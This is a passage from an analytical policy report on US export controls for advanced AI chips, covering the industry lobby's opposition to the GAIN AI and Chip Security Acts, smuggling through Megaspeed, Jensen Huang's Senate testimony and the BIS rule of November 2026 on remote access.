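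Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, wanted the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft, not to endorse deals that companies would have pursued anyway. Salesforce illustrates the problem, since it says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Until the consortia begin to report sales, it will not be clear whether the programme brings in new customers or only endorses business with existing ones.

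### Neuffer against two bills in Congress

Neuffer first used the Action Plan publicly to defend exports against Congress. In a September 2025 letter opposing the GAIN AI Act, he wrote that the bill would "directly undermine the administration's AI Action Plan". Under the bill, exporters would have faced a presumption of denial unless they could certify that no American buyer was waiting.

He argued that almost no company could sign such a certificate. One American customer could hold up an export indefinitely just by expressing interest in buying. Manufacturers produce many of these chips to order, so the normal production time might count as a backlog. Applicants would have to publish confidential details about prices and customers, which Neuffer said raised antitrust problems. The bill would also have covered chips for games consoles and routine transfers within a company.

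These are strong objections to the bill's drafting, but they do not undermine its purpose. Its supporters, led in the Senate by the Republican Jim Banks, argued that American companies should not have to wait behind buyers in China for scarce chips. Neuffer replied that the requirements were not needed to ensure an adequate domestic supply, but he gave no figures on orders or waiting times. SIA's position is also somewhat awkward, because Neuffer objected in September to making chip companies prefer American buyers, although SIA had wanted the government to prefer American chips in March.

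Neuffer asked Congress to leave the GAIN AI Act out of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which attracts unrelated measures because it nearly always passes. Congress left the act out of the final version in December 2025.

The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sold abroad to have a security mechanism that shows whether someone has diverted them. In a March 2026 statement, published in full in DQIndia's *Semiconductor Industry Association statement on Chip Security Act*, Neuffer said that SIA's members "strongly oppose the illicit diversion and misuse of our chip technologies". But he would not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He warned that costly and unproven features could weaken foreign trust in American chips and hurt the effort to export the American AI stack.

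The best-known mechanism estimates a chip's location by timing its replies. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the key. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is roughly where it should be, but cannot find one that someone has disconnected from the network.

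The bill is also less rigid than Neuffer's phrase suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger who claims no legal expertise, quotes the House Foreign Affairs Committee's March 2026 version. That version would give Commerce a year to impose the requirement, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law. Periodic inspections of the buyer's data centre would qualify, so an exporter might not need to change the chip. Rehman complains that the bill is too weak, because a buyer who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first.

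Nvidia may have undercut the point about feasibility. It privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that the tracking requirements were technically doable, according to an *MIT Technology Review* report summarised by Newsroom America in November 2026. The questions of cost and trust, which are the stronger part of Neuffer's case, remain open. But buyers under the export programme must already accept American security requirements, and a location check would add to those. Supporters also see the bill as a way to protect the American lead. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Pass the Chip Security Act* (2026) argues that adversaries want to "pirate and profit from" American innovation and that the bill would help stop them.

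Neuffer could not say that the whole Action Plan supported his side, because it also called for Commerce to pursue location verification. However, the plan proposed developing it with industry, while the bill would make some form of checking compulsory by a fixed date.

By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the next defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In November, Rehman reported that the Chip Security Act was part of the negotiations over the final text, which was due in December. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of bills on chip sales to China to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott had been copied in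 on Neuffer's letter the year before. Congress had not yet decided whether to include the Chip Security Act.

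## The case for broader controls and where it conflicts with SIA's

People who want broader controls on AI chips argue that computing power is the one ingredient of advanced AI that a government can count. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but advanced chips are physical objects that only a few factories can make, and a data centre full of them is hard to hide. Sastry, Heim and colleagues made this argument at length in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), about a year before the AI Diffusion Rule.

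Defenders of the rule add that it matters where the chips are. The American government can inspect a data centre in Virginia, help protect it from spies and order its owner to drop a customer. It can do much of this through a close ally too, but elsewhere it often has to take the buyer's word. In the fact sheet that accompanied the rule, the Biden White House warned against offshoring AI and wanted to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". SIA also wants the world's AI to run on American technology, but it thinks selling the chips is enough, while the Biden administration wanted a say over who uses them as well.

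The Trump administration has since described the danger in similar terms. In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that large amounts of computing power could support weapons of mass destruction, "coordinated cyber-espionage" and disinformation. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, gave a more immediate example in its introduction to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), a Q&A on chip controls with its senior fellow Chris McGuire. It said the National Security Agency and large technology companies had urged organisations in early December to upgrade their encryption because advances in AI had put current systems at risk.

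The AI developer Anthropic put the case for tighter controls to the White House on 6 March 2025, eight days before SIA filed the submission that cites it. Anthropic expected very powerful AI systems by late 2026 or early 2027, so it thought even a short American lead in computing power was worth protecting. It proposed that:

- countries at high risk of smuggling sign an agreement with Washington before hosting more than 50,000 American chips;
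- BIS lower the small-order exception of about 1,700 H100s, which Anthropic valued at roughly $40 million;
- Congress give BIS more money for enforcement.

SIA thought faster chips would soon make the exception too small for ordinary customers, while Anthropic thought it was already large enough to help smugglers.

Anthropic backed the rule again on 30 April 2025, though it also wanted to make it easier for Tier 2 countries with secure data centres to obtain more chips. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared direct chip sales to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

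Anthropic, like SIA, has a commercial interest in export controls. It buys very large amounts of computing power and competes with Chinese developers, so it gains if fewer chips go abroad. These interests are a reason to check both sides' claims against the evidence.

### Do limits push buyers to Chinese chips?

The Semiconductor Industry Association predicted in April 2025 that the rule would have the "perverse effect" of driving foreign customers to other suppliers, even ones with less advanced and less secure technology. It cited the two newspaper articles about Alibaba and Huawei as evidence.

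Neither article shows a customer turning to a Chinese supplier because of an American limit, the effect SIA described. The Huawei report dates from May 2024, eight months before BIS published the rule. The Alibaba report appeared six days after the rule's publication and almost four months before companies had to comply.

Defenders reply that Huawei had few chips to sell. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to customers in China. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed about 50,000 H100s into each Tier 2 country, so four countries that filled their caps would have bought as many chips as Huawei could make that year. Huawei's chips were also weaker. In December 2025 McGuire estimated that Huawei produced about 5 per cent as much total AI computing power as Nvidia,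 and he expected that figure to fall to about 2 per cent by 2027.

Both estimates are from 2025, one by an official defending American policy and the other by an advocate of strict controls. Huawei has had a year to expand since then, but it would have had to expand very fast to supply much of the world. An episode in Malaysia also suggests that its supply abroad was limited. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national project using Huawei's AI chips. The government backed away from the announcement within a day, and Huawei said it had not sold Ascend chips in the country.

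SIA's argument is stronger over a longer period. A Chinese chipmaker with guaranteed customers can spend the revenue on better products, and software written for its chips makes it harder for those customers to return to Nvidia. Something like this has happened in China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. But Beijing was also telling its companies to buy Chinese, so American controls explain only part of the fall. And the AI Diffusion Rule mattered most for countries like India and Malaysia, because China was already under restrictions.

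The Trump administration partly accepted the argument about lost customers. In January 2026 it created a process for approving sales to China of chips in the class of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. BIS reviews each application individually. Under conditions published in the Federal Register, a company may ship no more than half as many units of a product to China and Macau as it ships for use in the United States. A company that sold a million of these chips in the United States could apply to send up to 500,000 to China, ten times the number that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a Tier 2 country.

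The same conditions require that exports to China not take foundry capacity away from American customers. The requirement resembles the idea behind the GAIN AI Act, which Neuffer had opposed four months earlier, but BIS applied it only to sales to China.

Defenders of controls would rather limit what Huawei can make than compete with it for customers. McGuire expects Congress to pass the MATCH Act by the end of 2026. The act would ban exports to China of all immersion lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML, which he calls the most sophisticated chipmaking tools China can still buy. The AI Overwatch Act, which he also expects to pass, would write into law for at least 18 months the existing restrictions on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China.

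### Can diversion be contained without worldwide limits?

SIA offered no detailed plan for stopping diversion without the caps, and the size of the problem was disputed. When Anthropic wrote about smuggling in April 2025, Nvidia dismissed its examples as "tall tales". Huang said the following month that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion.

CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count smuggled goods directly. If the middle estimate is right and the chips were all comparable to the H100, the total was almost three times the AI Diffusion Rule's cap for a single country.

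Official cases cover much less than CNAS estimates. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth about $390 million. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas by a Texas company and its owner in a scheme involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. At Anthropic's price of $40 million for 1,700 chips, the Texas case comes to about 6,800 H100s, or 5 per cent of the CNAS middle estimate for one year. Prosecutors may be finding only a small part of the smuggling, or the CNAS estimate may be too high.

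Huang acknowledged diversion in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the chair, Tim Scott (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules and was strengthening its safeguards. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) compares the testimony with his earlier statements.

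Much of the questioning was about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Reports put its deals with Nvidia at $12 billion and suggest that some of the chips may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

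As McGuire explains, exporters shipped billions of dollars' worth of chips to Megaspeed without a licence because on paper it was a Singaporean company. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. Huang said he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips and could not answer for whom his customers sold to. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but McGuire found the answers "evasive and noncommittal", and the number is still missing.

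Megaspeed is the best argument for something like the AI Diffusion Rule. Singapore was in Tier 2, so exporters would have needed a licence for anything beyond the small-order exception. At Anthropic's price, the H100s allowed under the country cap would have cost about $1.2 billion, a tenth of the value of the reported deals. The comparison is rough because the deals may have covered several years, several countries and newer chips. Even so, business on that scale probably could not have gone ahead without BIS examining the buyer.

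But the sales may already have been illegal. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. If Megaspeed was Chinese-owned, the remedy was a better check on its ownership, not a quota for Singapore. Defenders of broader controls would answer that a licence requirement provides that check, because an official reviews the buyer before the chips leave. McGuire takes the case as a warning against "outsourcing export control enforcement to private companies".

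The defenders are right about licensing, at least for countries where diversion is common. Their case for worldwide caps is weaker. A cap on Portugal or Poland would have done nothing about Megaspeed, and reviewing orders from every Tier 2 country would have taken up the time of an agency that SIA already thought too small for the job. Under a narrower system, smugglers may move to a country outside it. The government then has to notice and react, and it was slow to react to Megaspeed.

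### Should controls cover remote access?

SIA said in both of its 2025 submissions that remote access falls "outside semiconductor companies' ability to control". That was fair, because Nvidia normally cannot see who rents a chip after selling it to a cloud company.

A chipmaker has some influence over its cloud customers, however, because it can ask those it certifies whom they intend to serve. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, when, according to McGuire, it had no customers, almost no money and no experience of running a data centre.

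Megaspeed's main customer was reportedly Alibaba. SIA had cited Alibaba's foreign expansion as evidence that buyers could turn to alternatives to American technology, but if the report is correct, Alibaba was relying on American chips.

The AI Diffusion Rule dealt with renting chips mostly indirectly. Its caps limited how many chips could be rented in Tier 2 countries, and the largest cloud companies had to meet security conditions to build beyond the caps. The rule's new controls on model weights would also have made it harder for a Chinese company to take home a very large model it had trained abroad on American chips. But those controls did not apply to published weights. Many leading Chinese developers publish theirs, so they could have rented the chips, released the model and used it freely.

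When the administration stopped enforcing the rule, it gave up these partial remedies. The guidance it issued the same day covered only AI training that the exporter knew was for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, and ordinary commercial renting remained legal. But the gap predated the rescission. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had exploited such loopholes "for years".

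There is a reasonable case for leaving chip rental unrestricted. A cloud company can cut off a customer who misbehaves, which a seller can't do once a chip is in China. Chinese developers who rent American chips also have less reason to buy Huawei's. But customers keep the models they have trained after losing access, so the cloud company has to recognise a dangerous project while it is under way. The administration moved towards control in stages. In January 2026 it made buyers of H200-class chips in China screen their own customers for unauthorised remote access, and ten months later it extended controls to data centres around the world.

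### The clarification of 31 May 2026

BIS first had to clear up an ambiguity it had created. The November 2023 requirement was separate in the export regulations until the AI Diffusion Rule moved it, for the most powerful class of chips, into the new worldwide licence requirement. BIS then announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, so exporters could wonder whether it had also stopped enforcing the November 2023 one.

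The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) says that the policy of non-enforcement never applied to the buyers that the 2023 requirement covered. BIS let genuine data-centre operators keep using chips they already had "until further notice". CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance as a response to confusion in the industry.

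The confusion may have done harm, but this is disputed. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an 18-month gap in enforcement may have let Chinese companies buy Blackwell chips without licences, and that Trump officials denied there had been a gap. The 18-month figure is too high, because the guidance came about twelve and a half months after BIS announced the rescission and less than seventeen months after it published the rule. The officials are right that the licence requirement never lapsed in law. But SIA's Aaron Woolf told BIS in June 2025 that some members doubted whether the 2023 controls still applied, and a company with that doubt might well have shipped chips without a licence.

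### The rule of 16 November 2026

The new rule has an unusual origin. BIS issued it, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. It imposes licence requirements on several groups:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will give a company headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to a significant volume of computing power.
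- Owners and operators of foreign data centres need one if they begin providing such access later, even if they had no part in the original export.
- Data centres that were already providing it must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".
- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the exporter files reports.

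BIS will consider applications for the data-centre licences case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The exemption depends on how a customer uses the chips, so somebody has to check that a company renting them for a recommender system is not also training a language model.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for significant access as 12 million TPP, at one data centre or across several that work as a unit. In H100s:

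- Remote-access threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips
- The same threshold with chips four times as powerful: about 190 chips

This threshold is less than half of the AI Diffusion Rule's small-order exception, though that was a yearly allowance for each buyer. It is also low for training, since 760 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed for 90 days perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a fortieth of the 10²⁶ at which the rule's controls on model weights began. Because the threshold is fixed, ordinary customers will reach it with fewer chips each year, which was SIA's complaint about the old exception.

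The rule also restores older licence requirements for several country groups, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, can add any other country after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser, and he does not need the agreement of either. Commerce will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond by restricting imports, requiring new licences or blacklisting companies. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, describes Lutnick's discretion as wide. The AI Diffusion Rule set its limit in advance, so a cloud company planning a data centre in the Philippines could at least look it up. Now the company may order chips when no limit applies and find that it needs a licence by the time they are ready to ship.

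The rule partly meets SIA's four tests. It removes the caps and leaves many former Tier 2 countries without a general licence requirement, which should help American companies keep foreign customers. It will encourage Chinese companies that rent American chips to look for Chinese ones, but the government has decided to accept that effect. SIA also wanted an assessment of whether buyers could get comparable products elsewhere, but BIS chose the five countries on a different criterion, their risk of diversion.

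The text does worst on simplicity. It runs to 132 pages and requires exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. Officials looked beyond chip companies, as SIA had suggested, but they also required chip exporters to find out whom a data centre will serve.

McGuire called the rule "a positive step" and said more was necessary. SIA responded on the day of the announcement, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. Michael Robbins, by then SIA's president and CEO, rather than Neuffer, gave the association's first official response to the regulation that repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies and trade bodies have until 19 January 2027 to submit comments to BIS.
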